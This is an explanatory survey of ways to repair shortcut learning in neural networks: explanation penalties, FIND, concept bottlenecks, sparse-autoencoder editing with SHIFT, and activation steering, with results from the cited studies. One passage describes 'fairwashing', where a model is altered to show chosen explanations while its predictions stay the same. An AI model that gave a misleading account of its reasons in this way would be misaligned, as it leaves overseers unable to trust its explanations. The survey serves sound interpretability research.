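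### Comparing the two routes

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared both routes on the digits and the clothing. Without corrections, the network scored 78.9% on digits and 58.3% on clothing. When trained on pictures without squares, it scored 98.8% and 89.1%. The table shows how many percentage points each route added when the marks covered the whole square or only part of it.

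| | Digits, whole | Digits, part | Clothing, whole | Clothing, part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | 20.0 | 6.7 | 29.4 | 3.4 |
| Gradient penalty | 19.9 | 19.6 | 31.1 | 24.2 |

Both methods repaired the network almost fully when the marks covered the whole square, but counterexamples did much worse when the marks covered only part of it, because every copy still contained some of the square. Counterexamples also needed considerably more marked pictures than the gradient penalty, which needed only a few dozen, and they take extra storage. However, they work with any kind of model, while the gradient penalty needs one whose output changes smoothly with its input.

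Friedrich and colleagues also tried arbitrary marks. CDEP, a penalty based on a different explanation method, raised accuracy on digits by 17.8 points with arbitrary marks and 18.2 with correct ones. A CDEP user who marked the square would see the model improve and might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the marks caused the improvement.

Both routes require the user to know which parts are irrelevant, but not which parts are relevant. Irrelevant parts are usually easier to identify, but the network can still learn another shortcut. In a collection of photographs of skin lesions, about half of the harmless lesions have a coloured patch beside them. After Friedrich and colleagues penalised reliance on the patches, the explanations highlighted dark corners in the photographs, which nobody had marked. A user could mark the corners too, but only after noticing them. Neither route improved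 accuracy on this collection.

*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) reports results for skin lesions by group. The gradient penalty raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but accuracy on cancerous lesions fell from 79.6% to 63.2%, so a clinic might well prefer the model trained without the penalty.

For people who don't know what to mark, Ross and colleagues suggest training several models in turn, penalizing each for relying on whatever the earlier ones used most. An expert then picks the model with the most sensible explanations. With the digits, the second model ignored the squares, but some later ones used them again.

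### When only the explanation changes

The main objection to the penalty is that a network can satisfy it by having an acceptable explanation without making its decisions for acceptable reasons. In the desert camel example, if every training photograph has either no sand or nothing but sand, the score 3*s*² − 2*s*³ has a slope of zero at all of them, so the penalty is zero even though the network relies only on sand. According to *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020), someone can also deliberately alter a model so that it yields almost any chosen explanations while its probabilities stay the same.

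Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (explanatory interactive learning), found signs of the problem in the digit network. Before correction, gradient explanations highlighted 23% of the area of the grey squares and LIME highlighted 60%. After training with the gradient penalty, those figures were 0% and 32%. Penalising several kinds of explanation at once made the methods agree better, though LIME still highlighted at least 28%. LIME may have wrongly highlighted the squares, since the network's accuracy on digits with misleading squares was 98.8%, as good as that of a network trained without any.

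A direct test has to measure behaviour and explanations separately. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) did this with pictures of clothing pasted onto photographs. They added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square, a type of background matched to the type of clothing, or a tint over the whole picture. They then gave the training program the outline of each garment. One method used the outline to add images of the garment alone to the training data. Others used it to penalise explanations that fell outside the garment or didn't match its outline.

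The explanation methods increased the share of highlighting on the garment by up to 14 percentage points, averaged over the settings, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points when the shortcut no longer matched the clothing. Changing the data raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points and made the network rely more on the garment. It worked best for squares and backgrounds. The tint also covers the garment, so cutting away the rest of the picture doesn't remove it. Both approaches' figures are best cases, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose each method's strength using test pictures without the shortcut, which someone debugging a real model may not have.

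The penalty did far better in the digit experiments of Ross and colleagues, which used a tiny network. The main network here was ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with 18 layers. In a larger network, the output can change sharply between one photograph and the next, so a flat slope at the training photographs guarantees less about the output elsewhere.

### Making the penalty harder to satisfy

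Heo and colleagues explain that the gradient penalty works reliably only if something else keeps the network smooth, such as a strong third term in the loss. But smoothing also weakens the network's use of the relevant parts. They instead search for the change to the marked pixels that most harms the network's answer, and train the network to get the altered picture right. The altered picture resembles a counterexample, except that the software looks for the worst change instead of making a random one.

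They tried it on a harder version of the digits in which half of each picture was misleading, on plant leaves photographed against a distracting background, and on the skin lesions.

| Training method | Digits, average | Leaves, worst group | Skin lesions, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.1% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Worst-case changes | 67.6% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
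| Both | 96.9% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

The combination helped most with the digits. Half a picture contains too many pixels for the search to find every harmful change, and the gradient penalty seems to protect against some of the changes that the search misses.

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, strengthened the penalty. They applied it to the steepest slope within a small distance of each training example, changing only the marked features to search for it. In the desert example, the slope is zero when the background is all sand but 0.54 when it is 90% sand, so this penalty would detect the network's reliance on sand if the search reached that far. Finding the steepest point exactly is impractical, so they approximated it. Their method made about a fifth fewer errors than the best earlier ones, and it worked with marks on only 20% of the training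 examples. They tested it on networks up to the size of ResNet-18 and BERT, a 2018 language model with roughly 100 million weights, whereas current language models are thousands of times larger.

### How well people mark

In nearly all these experiments, the marks came with the dataset or from software that had been given the shortcut's location. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) studied the marks people make. In two studies, 713 people saw blurred photographs of faces, each with a box that supposedly showed what had led a classifier to detect a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it onto the face.

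In the first study, people's boxes covered 76% of the face on average, with 88% on easy images and 62% on difficult ones. The researchers mainly tested whether seeing the classifier's mistakes early or late affected people's corrections, and found only small effects. The classifier was fictitious, so no model learned from the corrections, and the studies can't show whether the corrections would have improved a real one.

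If software treated everything outside such a box as irrelevant, it would penalise the network for using about a quarter of the face. The partial marks in Friedrich and colleagues' benchmark had a milder fault, since they missed some of the shortcut but did not cover the digit. The participants also knew in advance that the network should use the face. A doctor looking at highlights on a skin lesion would first have to decide which highlights were wrong.

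## What can people do when some of a model's parts are exposed to them?

A user who marks sand as irrelevant cannot choose which of the network's weights change as a result. A grey-box interface gives people more direct control by showing them some of the network's parts. For instance, it might list things the network has learned to detect, with a switch to turn each one on or off.

The interface's designer has to choose which parts to show. A cow classifier might produce many thousands of numbers for each photograph in its earlier layers, then condense them into 30 just before its answer. A person can look through 30 parts in about an hour, but a fault in an earlier layer may not show up as any one of them. The parts also need names, because a label like "unit 17" doesn't tell a person what the part responds to. The developer can choose the names in advance and train the network to match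 them, or somebody can inspect each part after training and describe what it seems to respond to.

The designer must also decide which changes to allow, and whether they last or apply only to a single input. Switching a part off is easy to understand and to undo, but it can't supply anything the network lacks. If no part of the cow classifier responds to humps, it will hardly be able to tell the animals apart once a user switches off its grass detector.

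### Reusing parts of an existing network

An image classifier typically has layers that extract features, such as edges and corners, and a final layer that turns the features into an answer. As Microsoft's *Transfer learning* explains, the feature layers should in theory work for any set of images with the same dimensions. A developer can therefore keep them and train only a new final layer, a method called transfer learning. If the old layers turn a photograph into 512 numbers, a new layer for cows and camels needs 512 weights and one constant for each animal, or 1,026 numbers in all, and can be trained on relatively few photographs. However, the new layer still works from whatever features the old layers detect, including grass.

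In the interactive version, users themselves transfer what a large general model has learned to a smaller specialised one, according to *How Do UX Practitioners Communicate AI as a Design Material?* (2023). Mishra and Rzeszotarski studied how people without machine-learning training do this in *Designing Interactive Transfer Learning Tools for ML Non-Experts* (2021). According to a news report from the engineering institution IET, they asked how to design a system that could teach people who know their own field well, but have little algorithmic expertise, to use existing models in their work.

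*DuetML* (2024) summarises the result as a set of data-driven and perception-driven strategies. With the cow classifier, someone using a data-driven strategy might keep a part because the score is higher with it, while someone using a perception-driven strategy might keep it because the things it responds to look right. Either strategy could preserve a grass detector, which raises the score on the original 1,000 photographs and responds to scenes where people expect to see cows. The interface can also influence the choice. *Establishing Heuristics for Improving the Usability of GUI Machine Learning Tools* (Yamani, Alshammare and Baslyman, 2024) cites a warning, from work on transfer learning with images, that too much built-in guidance may force people to follow a pattern the interface conveys.

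*Explainability via Interactivity?* (Wang and An, 2021) describes a tool by Mishra and Rzeszotarski that let users drag a grey square over any part of an image and watch the prediction change. This is a sensible test for a small object, but it can miss the model's reliance on the background. In the desert camel example, covering a tenth of the sand lowers the score only from 1 to 0.97, so a user might conclude that the sand doesn't matter.

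Wang and An built a phone app that shows part of what happens inside a network. The user photographs an object, and the app gives the three most likely labels from a ready-made classifier with about 1,000 categories. Red squares mark the regions that contributed most to each label. To find these regions, the software multiplies each activation in the last feature layer by its weight for that label, then adds up the results at each position in the picture.

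Thirty design students used the app in a course, and the researchers interviewed three of them. One student found that the network classified his smartwatch as a digital watch with 82.3% confidence when the screen was on and 29.1% when it was dimmed. When he took the watch off his arm, the network classified it as a remote control. He guessed that any cylinder could replace the arm, so he strapped the watch to a bottle, and the network recognized it as a watch again. The red squares can show that the region around the watch matters, but only the bottle test showed that the network didn't need an actual arm. The students could not change the network, so a student who disliked its dependence on arms could not remove it.

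### Switching off what a text classifier has learned

*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) used people's judgements to change a network's parts. Its text classifiers each had 30 learned features. Each feature detected patterns of two, three or four consecutive words, and its value for a text was the strength of the best match. The software displayed each feature's best matches from the training texts as a word cloud, with stronger matches in larger type. One cloud included "love my" and "loves his".

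The classifier's last layer calculates

*p* = softmax((*W* ⊙ *Q*)*f* + *b*).

Here *f* is the list of 30 feature values, *W* holds a weight for each feature and label, and *b* holds a constant for each label. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *Q* is a table of the same shape as *W*, initially filled with ones, and ⊙ multiplies each weight by the matching entry in *Q*. Setting a feature's column in *Q* to zero disconnects that feature from every label. The software then retrains the last layer on the original data without changing the features.

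Suppose a woman's biography matches a "surgical" feature, which adds 2 to the score for surgeon, and a "she" feature, which adds 3 to the score for nurse. The classifier answers "nurse". If someone disconnects the "she" feature, the score for nurse drops to 0 and the classifier answers "surgeon".

In the debugging experiments, ten online workers looked at each word cloud and chose the label it belonged with, or said it could be either. The software disabled a feature if the majority's choice differed from the label favoured by that feature's weights. The workers therefore didn't need to know how the classifier worked, but they never saw how their answers changed it. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues trained three classifiers for each task and averaged the results.

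One task was to tell surgeons' biographies from nurses', where gender is spuriously correlated with occupation. The researchers measured bias by comparing each gender's error rate with the overall rate and adding the absolute differences. If a classifier mistakes 10% of all surgeons for nurses, but 4% of the men and 22% of the women, the bias is 0.06 + 0.12 = 0.18. The researchers disabled about 11 of the 30 features based on the workers' answers. Bias fell from 0.250 to 0.163 in mistaking surgeons for nurses, and from 0.338 to 0.149 in mistaking nurses for surgeons.

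Some bias remained because many features combined gender with occupation. One feature responded to phrases like "his surgical expertise", and most workers reasonably assigned it to surgeons. When one person went through the word clouds again and disabled every feature with prominent gendered words, bias fell further, and the F1 score dropped only from 0.950 to 0.933.

The same procedure failed on a classifier for abusive messages, which tended to treat messages about women as abusive. Disabling 12 features based on the workers' answers increased gender bias. Again, many of the remaining features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women. Disabling every feature associated with a gendered word, 18 of the 30, reduced bias on three of the four measures, but F1 fell by 4% on the original collection of messages and 1% on a second one.

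Disabling features also helped a classifier work on text from a different source. The classifier had learned to separate Christian from atheist posts in old internet discussion groups, partly by the names of people who often posted about atheism. After researchers disabled about 14 features, its F1 score fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on the discussion groups but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the two subjects. A developer who tested the classifier only on the discussion groups would have rejected the repair.

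Workers in the biography and abuse experiments had some help. They were told firmly not to count gendered words as evidence for either label, which means someone had already identified the fault. The method also takes a lot of labour. Thirty features with ten votes each require 300 answers per classifier, and BERT's 768 final features would require 7,680.

### Building a model around named concepts

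A developer can name a model's parts before training instead of afterwards. A concept bottleneck model, a design named in 2020, first estimates how likely each concept on a list of named concepts is to apply to the input. It then calculates its answer from those estimates alone. A user who sees a wrong estimate can replace it, and the model recalculates the answer.

Suppose such a model scores photographs of cows and camels by

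score = 4 × hump − 2 × horns − 1,

and a positive score means "camel". For a camel on grass, it estimates 0.1 for a hump and 0.3 for horns, which gives 0.4 − 0.6 − 1 = −1.2, so it answers "cow". The user can see the hump and changes 0.1 to 1. The score becomes 4 − 0.6 − 1 = 2.4, and the answer becomes "camel".

The correction is easy because the user only has to know what a hump looks like. But it fixes the model's answer for only one photograph, and the model will make the same mistake with the next camel on grass. A lasting repair requires further training, which can start with the hump detector because the correction showed that the error was there and not in the formula.

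The design also has drawbacks during training. With ten concepts, 1,000 photographs need 10,000 concept labels, and some will be harder to assign than the label for humps. The list of concepts may also leave out something the task requires. If it included horns but not humps, the model would have trouble distinguishing a camel from a hornless cow.

Another difficulty is leakage, in which the concept estimates carry information that their names don't mention. Suppose the estimate for horns is 0.10 for hornless animals on grass and 0.02 for hornless animals on sand. A user would read both as "no horns". But if the model's second stage calculates

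score for cow = 50 × (horns − 0.06),

the score is +2 on grass and −2 on sand, and the model is again classifying hornless animals by their background. This can happen when both stages train together, because small differences in the estimates help to lower the loss.

Leakage can make a correct edit produce a wrong answer. For a hornless cow on grass, the model correctly answers "cow" when its estimate for horns is 0.10. If a user sets the estimate to 0 to confirm that there are no horns, the score falls to −3 and the answer changes to "camel". Rounding every estimate to 0 or 1 before the second stage would block this leak, but the model would then treat an estimate of 0.51 the same as 0.99.

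### Splitting activations into finer parts

Large language models don't come with a list of concepts, and their individual units are hard to name because each may respond to several unrelated things. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues noted a smaller version of this problem in FIND, where disabling a feature that detects both useful and harmful patterns stops the model from using either.

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate such mixtures. It is a second network, trained on the first one's activations, which rewrites them as a sum:

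*x* = *f*₁*v*₁ + *f*₂*v*₂ + … + *b* + *ε*.

*x* is the list of activations at one place in the model. Each *v* is a fixed pattern of activations, called a direction, and *f* is the strength of that pattern for the current input. The constant *b* is the same for every input, and *ε* is the part of *x* that the other terms don't reproduce. Training makes *ε* small but also penalises the sum of the strengths, so most of them are zero for any given input.

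Suppose a model has two units, with activations (3, 4), and the autoencoder has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could reproduce the activations with 3 of the first direction and 4 of the second, for a total strength of 7, or with 5 of the third direction alone. The penalty is smaller for the second option because its total strength is only 5. If the third direction stands for feminine pronouns, the autoencoder has found one component for something the model represents across both units.

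The training doesn't name the components, so people name each one by reading texts in which it is strongly active. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) report that online workers rated these components significantly more interpretable than the model's own units. The overview *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) also describes them as far more interpretable than raw activations.

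However, there are too many components for anyone to inspect by hand. Marks and colleagues trained separate autoencoders for three places in each of the six layers of Pythia-70M, a small language model with about 70 million weights. Each place has 512 activations, and they used 64 components for every activation, which makes 32,768 components per place and more than half a million in total. The autoencoders also failed to reproduce between 1% and 15% of the variation in activations, so the components don't capture everything the model does.

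### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to repair a classifier that labeled biographies as belonging to professors or nurses. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women. Reweighting the data couldn't help because it contained no female professors or male nurses to give more weight to.

Their method, SHIFT, first finds the components that matter to the classifier's answers. A component's effect for a given biography is the change in loss when the software sets that component to zero. If this lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss rises by ln 0.9 − ln 0.6, or 0.41. Testing every component separately would take too long, so the software estimates the effects from gradients.

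A gradient at a single point can mislead, so the researchers added up gradients at ten points between zero and the component's actual value. For the desert camel, the gradients at 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% sand average 0.99, close to the true change of 1.

This left 67 components to inspect. For each one, the researchers read the passages that activated it most and looked at which words became more or less likely when they removed it. They judged 55 irrelevant to a person's profession, including some that promoted words associated with women, and set all 55 to zero. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

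| Classifier | Right profession | Answer matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Answer from concept scores | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 components removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The middle column shows how often the classifier called a man a professor or a woman a nurse, so 50% means its answers had no overall connection with gender. Removing the components got rid of most of that connection. Retraining then improved accuracy even though it used the same biographies of male professors and female nurses, presumably because the classifier had little gender information left to learn from.

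The classifier in the second row works somewhat like a concept bottleneck model, since its only input is how closely each biography matches a set of concepts. Its answers still matched gender 60.1% of the time, which could be due to leakage or to concepts that genuinely differ between the men's and women's biographies.

The human judgements seem to have been good. When the researchers instead used the balanced biographies to find and remove the 55 components that contributed most to predicting gender, accuracy on profession was the same, 88.5%, but accuracy for the worst group was only 62.9%. Removing 55 of the model's ordinary units, chosen the same way, left accuracy for the worst group at 41.5%. The researchers gave up on judging these units by eye because they could interpret almost none of them.

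Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a method for people who don't know in advance what is wrong. But in this experiment the researchers judged the components themselves, and they had set up the data so that gender would be the shortcut. A hospital manager looking at the same 67 components would have less reason to suspect gender, and might not recognise what some of them were. SHIFT also requires training the autoencoders first, which takes a lot of computing power. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* still presents SHIFT in 2026 as a way to act on this kind of component, with a similar example about doctors and nurses.

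### When a part's name is misleading

All these methods assume that a part's name, or the word cloud used in its place, tells people what the part does. FIND's first experiment tested this on classifiers trained on only 500 restaurant reviews, so that some of their features would be poor. Workers rated how positive or negative each word cloud was, and a feature scored well if their ratings agreed with its weights. Disabling the ten highest-scoring features made the classifier much worse, while disabling the ten lowest-scoring ones made it slightly better. With product reviews in four categories, disabling the lowest ten did slight harm. On average, then, the word clouds were a fairly good guide to what the features did.

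The word clouds were a worse guide to individual features. Some workers thought one of the low-scoring clouds was positive, but its feature had a weight of 0.209 for positive reviews and 0.385 for negative ones, so it counted as evidence of a bad review. FIND catches this conflict because it compares people's answers with the weights. An interface that showed only the cloud and a switch would give the user no warning. The clouds also worked less well for another kind of network, possibly because they didn't describe its features accurately.

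A part's name usually describes what activates it, but its effect depends on what the rest of the network does with it. For example, Marks and colleagues found a component that is active on the objects of verbs and prepositions and makes "to" more likely as the next word. "Objects of verbs" and "predicts *to*" would both be fair names, but they would lead users to expect quite different results from switching the component off. It therefore helped that the researchers looked at a component's effects as well as the passages that activated it.

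Even an accurate name for a component may describe only the text that activates it most strongly. Suppose a component activates with strength 9 on "nursing" and 2 on "she". The passages that activate it most will all be about nursing, so an inspector will probably keep it. But in a biography that mentions nursing once and uses "she" ten times, the pronouns contribute more than the profession, 20 to 9.

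Several parts can also do the same job. When Pythia-70M continues a numbered sequence, it uses general components for "what comes next" and narrower ones that recognise an earlier item and copy from it. Someone who switches off the general components and sees no change could wrongly conclude that they played no part in counting.

People can check these names by experiment. If a component represents feminine pronouns, changing "she" to "he" in a biography should change its activation, and switching the component off should bring the classifier's answers to the two versions closer together. If the answers stay just as far apart, either the name is wrong or other parts carry the same information.

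## What happens when people adjust a model's activity while it runs?

In steering, a person changes some of the model's activations during a run and looks at the new output, whereas the workers who judged FIND's word clouds never saw how their answers changed the classifier. The person can also undo the change immediately, because the weights stay the same. This makes steering a quick way to test a guess about a fault. It is less clear that steering is a good way to control a model, because changing the activations usually affects more than the person intended.

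### Adding a direction

People usually steer a language model by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations in one or more layers. The simplest way to make one resembles the recipe for persona vectors. To steer a shopping assistant towards expensive presents, someone collects answers that would suit a luxury shopper and answers that would suit a shopper on a budget, runs both sets through the model, and records the activations. The steering vector is

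*v* = average activations for luxury answers − average activations for budget answers,

and during a run the software replaces the model's activations *h* with

*h* + α*v*.

A user would set the strength α with a slider. A positive α pushes the model towards luxury, a negative α pushes it towards budget, and zero leaves it unchanged.

Suppose a layer has two units, with average activations of (4, 3) for luxury answers and (1, −1) for budget answers, so *v* is (3, 4). If the activations partway through a new answer are (2, 1), α = 1 changes them to (5, 5) and α = −1 changes them to (−1, −3).

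The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of answers share, such as being in English and about shopping, but not accidental differences between them. If the luxury answers also happen to be longer and more formal, *v* will partly represent length and formality, and the assistant may become wordier as its suggestions become more expensive. A steering vector can pick up a spurious correlation from its examples, just as a classifier can.

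### Turning a component up or down

When a sparse autoencoder has already split the activations into components, a user can rescale one of them instead. If a component's strength is *a*, the software changes it to

*a*(1 + *m*),

where *m* runs from −1 to 1. At −1 the component disappears, at 0 nothing changes, and at 1 it doubles. This adds *m* × *a* times the component's direction to the activations, so it is also a form of steering, but the size of the push depends on how active the component already is. A component at zero stays at zero wherever the slider is. The slider can therefore remove or exaggerate something the model has detected in an input, but it can't introduce anything new, as adding a vector can.

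In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) built such sliders into SemanticLens, a web tool for inspecting CLIP, the model that matches images to text. For each photograph, the tool lists the components that most influence the answer, with a name and example images for each. It estimates influence by multiplying a component's activation by the gradient of the output. The gradient can mislead, as it did for the camel in the desert, so the slider is a useful check on the estimate.

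In one example, CLIP gave a photograph of a female doctor a 53% probability of showing a nurse and 42% of showing a doctor. A tool for inspecting the model estimated the influence of a component named "stethoscope" at 20.6 and of one named "woman" at 7.1. Setting the "woman" component to zero lowered "nurse" to 5% and raised "doctor" to 85%. The estimates alone would not have singled out that component, because "stethoscope" scored higher. Somebody had to know that a stethoscope is a sensible clue to a medical job and that being a woman is not a sensible reason to prefer "nurse".

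### Eight experts and two faults

Labarta and colleagues watched eight machine-learning researchers and engineers use the tool for about 40 minutes each. Seven had never steered a model before. In one task, CLIP labelled a picture of a banana as a zebra because of text in the picture. The other task involved gender and jobs. Participants saw the correct label in each task and started with only the list of components. They got the sliders once they had a theory about the fault or had stopped making progress.

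| | Writing in the picture | Gender and jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the fault | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Identified the component responsible | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Corrected the answer | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Average attempts needed | 2.1 | 1.5 |

All eight participants fixed both faults. One fixed the first fault on the fourth attempt by moving sliders and watching the result, without recognising the fault or finding the component responsible. Seven participants turned suspicious components down, while only two turned up components they wanted, such as the one for bananas. The tool may have encouraged turning components down by ranking them by their influence on the wrong answer.

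Only one participant understood what the slider did. Four thought it adjusted the model's weights, and another thought it fine-tuned the model. Someone who believes either of these things may expect the correction to last, but the next photograph goes through the same faulty model.

Before participants had sliders, two strongly trusted the explanations because they seemed plausible. Afterwards, six based their trust on how the model had responded to their changes. That is a better reason for trust, but Labarta and colleagues note that the sliders always came second, so familiarity with the task may explain part of the shift. The gender task also always followed the writing task, which may be why it took fewer attempts. They also warn that both faults were easy, since anyone could see the writing or the change of gender, and that a perfect success rate on them doesn't predict success with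 subtler faults.

Three participants objected that correcting the model's answer for one picture reveals little about its answers for others. The gender task used photographs of a doctor and a chief executive, so nobody had to check how removing "woman" would change the answer for a photograph of a real nurse. If the removal also moved 48 percentage points from "nurse" to other answers for that photograph, it would create a new error. One participant suggested showing a score for the whole model beside each slider, so that users could decide whether fixing one picture was worth the effects on others.

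### Changing a chatbot's guess about its user

A chatbot's answers can depend on the age, gender or income that a user's messages suggest. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces TalkTuner, which shows users the model's estimates of these traits and lets them change them. The researchers used two language models to generate 13,900 conversations with imaginary users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, then trained probes to predict each trait from the activations of Llama 2 Chat, a model with 13 billion weights.

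The software displays a guess by adding an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the gender of this user is", to the conversation and applying a probe to the activations at its last word. It changes the guess by adding the weights of a different probe to the activations in ten layers. The probes trained for steering worked better for this than the probes trained for reading, although the latter read traits more accurately. For each trait, the researchers steered answers to 30 questions towards two contrasting kinds of user and had GPT-4 match each answer to its user. Depending on the trait, GPT-4 matched the answers correctly for 93% to 100% of the questions when the researchers used the steering probes, and for 80% to 93% when they used the reading probes.

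Nineteen people, mostly students and researchers, used TalkTuner to get advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns of conversation, the displayed guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. Averaged over all turns, they were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). Even a wrong guess could be informative, as when one man kept getting suggestions for dresses and the display showed that the software had classified him as female.

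Nearly half the participants used the controls to find biased answers. When one of them set his socioeconomic status to "low", the chatbot cut his ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days, a bias the researchers had not expected. Three participants got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. Steering may push the activations further than an ordinary conversation would, so the Maldives result doesn't prove that the chatbot suggests shorter trips to people who sound poor. Someone could check by sending the same request without steering and mentioning a tight budget.

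On average, participants rated their wish to use the controls at 6 out of 7. Five compared the controls with writing prompts, without being asked to, and preferred the controls because they were simpler. But the controls covered only four traits, which the researchers had chosen in advance, whereas users can ask for anything in a prompt.

### Three ways to set the strength

*Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of choosing the steering strength α to suit a chatbot user's tastes. GPT-4o wrote contrasting answers for preferences such as luxury or budget shopping and touristy or hipster travel. The researchers trained a probe on each layer's activations and used the weights of the most accurate probes as steering vectors in their layers.

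They first tested five small models over a range of steering strengths. Moderate steering shifted the content of the answers fairly steadily, but strong steering garbled the text, and in some models this happened at much lower strengths than in others. To account for this, they divided the change in content by the relative rise in perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is and tends to increase when the text is garbled. If steering changed the content by 0.2 but doubled the perplexity, the adjusted effect would be 0.1. They then limited the controls to strengths at which the text stayed readable.

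Fourteen people planned things like gifts and holidays with Gemma 2 9B, a model with nine billion weights. They used it once without steering and once with each of three controls for the steering strength. The first control was a slider from −100 to 100. The second showed two answers before the conversation, one at −100 and one at 100, and asked which was better. If the user slightly preferred the answer at 100, the next comparison was between 0 and 100. The comparisons continued for two or three rounds. The third control tried to infer the strength from complaints in the user's messages, such as a request for something more affordable.

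| Control | Correlation between stated preference and the chatbot's answers | Steered in the right direction |
|---|---|---|
| Slider | 0.46 | 86% |
| Comparing answers | 0.59 | 86% |
| Inferred from messages | 0.14 | 57% |
| No steering | 0.03 | – |

The slider and the comparisons worked reasonably well, but inference from messages did little better than chance at finding the right direction. The figures are rough because each correlation treats every message as a separate result, though all the messages came from the same 14 people. Everyone also used the unsteered chatbot first. People sometimes changed their minds. For example, one man asked for diamond studs after his comparisons had set the chatbot to −75, close to the budget end.

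The ratings were less clear. People rated the slider about the same as the chatbot without steering, and only the comparison method scored significantly higher on satisfaction. Six people liked the slider best, five inference and three comparisons. Bo and colleagues report that each person's favourite beat the unsteered chatbot on every rating, but this test favours steering because the highest of three ratings will tend to beat a single rating even if people rate at random.

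### Steering or just asking?

A user who wants luxury presents could type "I like luxury presents". Prompting needs no access to activations, so steering should work at least as well if people are to bother with it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting and steering on 500 concepts, using Gemma 2 models with two and nine billion weights. Each method had to work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to ordinary requests.

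A language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the request, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency).

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. If any of the three ratings is zero, the whole score is zero, so a model gets no credit for only rambling about bridges. The researchers also tested how well each method could detect a concept in a text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

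| Method | Detecting the concept | Steering (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder component | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting outperformed every steering method, and fine-tuning ranked between prompting and ReFT-r1. Steering fell short even though the researchers tried 14 strengths for each concept and kept the one that worked best on a separate set of requests. With every steering method, answers became less relevant as the strength increased.

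The probe was almost the best method for detection but nearly the worst for steering, a much wider gap than TalkTuner had reported. A direction that separates two kinds of text isn't necessarily one the model's later layers use to choose words. TalkTuner and *Steerable Chatbots* still got useful results from probes, perhaps because they steered several layers at once and dealt with broad traits instead of 500 narrow topics.

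*AxBench* and *Steerable Chatbots* tested prompting under different conditions, which may explain why their results seem to disagree. In *AxBench*, a language model that knew the target concept wrote a careful prompt. In *Steerable Chatbots*, each conversation opened with a ready-made request that left out the user's preference. People then typed their own follow-ups, often mentioning what they wanted, but had no help with the wording. Both results could be true if a good prompt works better than most steering vectors but people often don't write one. In that case, a tool that turns a slider setting into a prompt might work better for them than steering.

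Whether steering works better than prompting also depends on the target. A prompt can directly ask a model to mention a topic, and *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) found that prompting was still the strongest method on the *AxBench* concepts. But its own steering method did better than prompting on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion with all three models tested.

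### Do readable components steer better?

The low score for sparse autoencoders was disappointing because their components have names that a non-expert can read. The score was low partly because of which components were chosen. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) distinguished components that respond to a concept in the input from components that push the output towards it, and found that few do both. Keeping only components with a strong effect on the output nearly tripled the autoencoders' steering score.

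Better names also help. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatically written names with tags that people had given to posts on question-and-answer sites. They named a component "baseball" if it was often active in posts with that tag and rarely in others. They also dropped components with little effect on the output and chose a separate strength for each of the rest. Steering with the remaining components then worked almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute, though not as well as prompting.

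In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked more generally whether readable components are better for steering. They trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three language models. To measure how interpretable an autoencoder was, they had a language model describe its components and then use the descriptions to predict which new texts would activate them. They measured steering with the *AxBench* score.

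The rankings of autoencoders by interpretability and by usefulness for steering had a Kendall correlation of 0.298, which is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable autoencoder in a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The link was clearest for autoencoders with very few components active at once.

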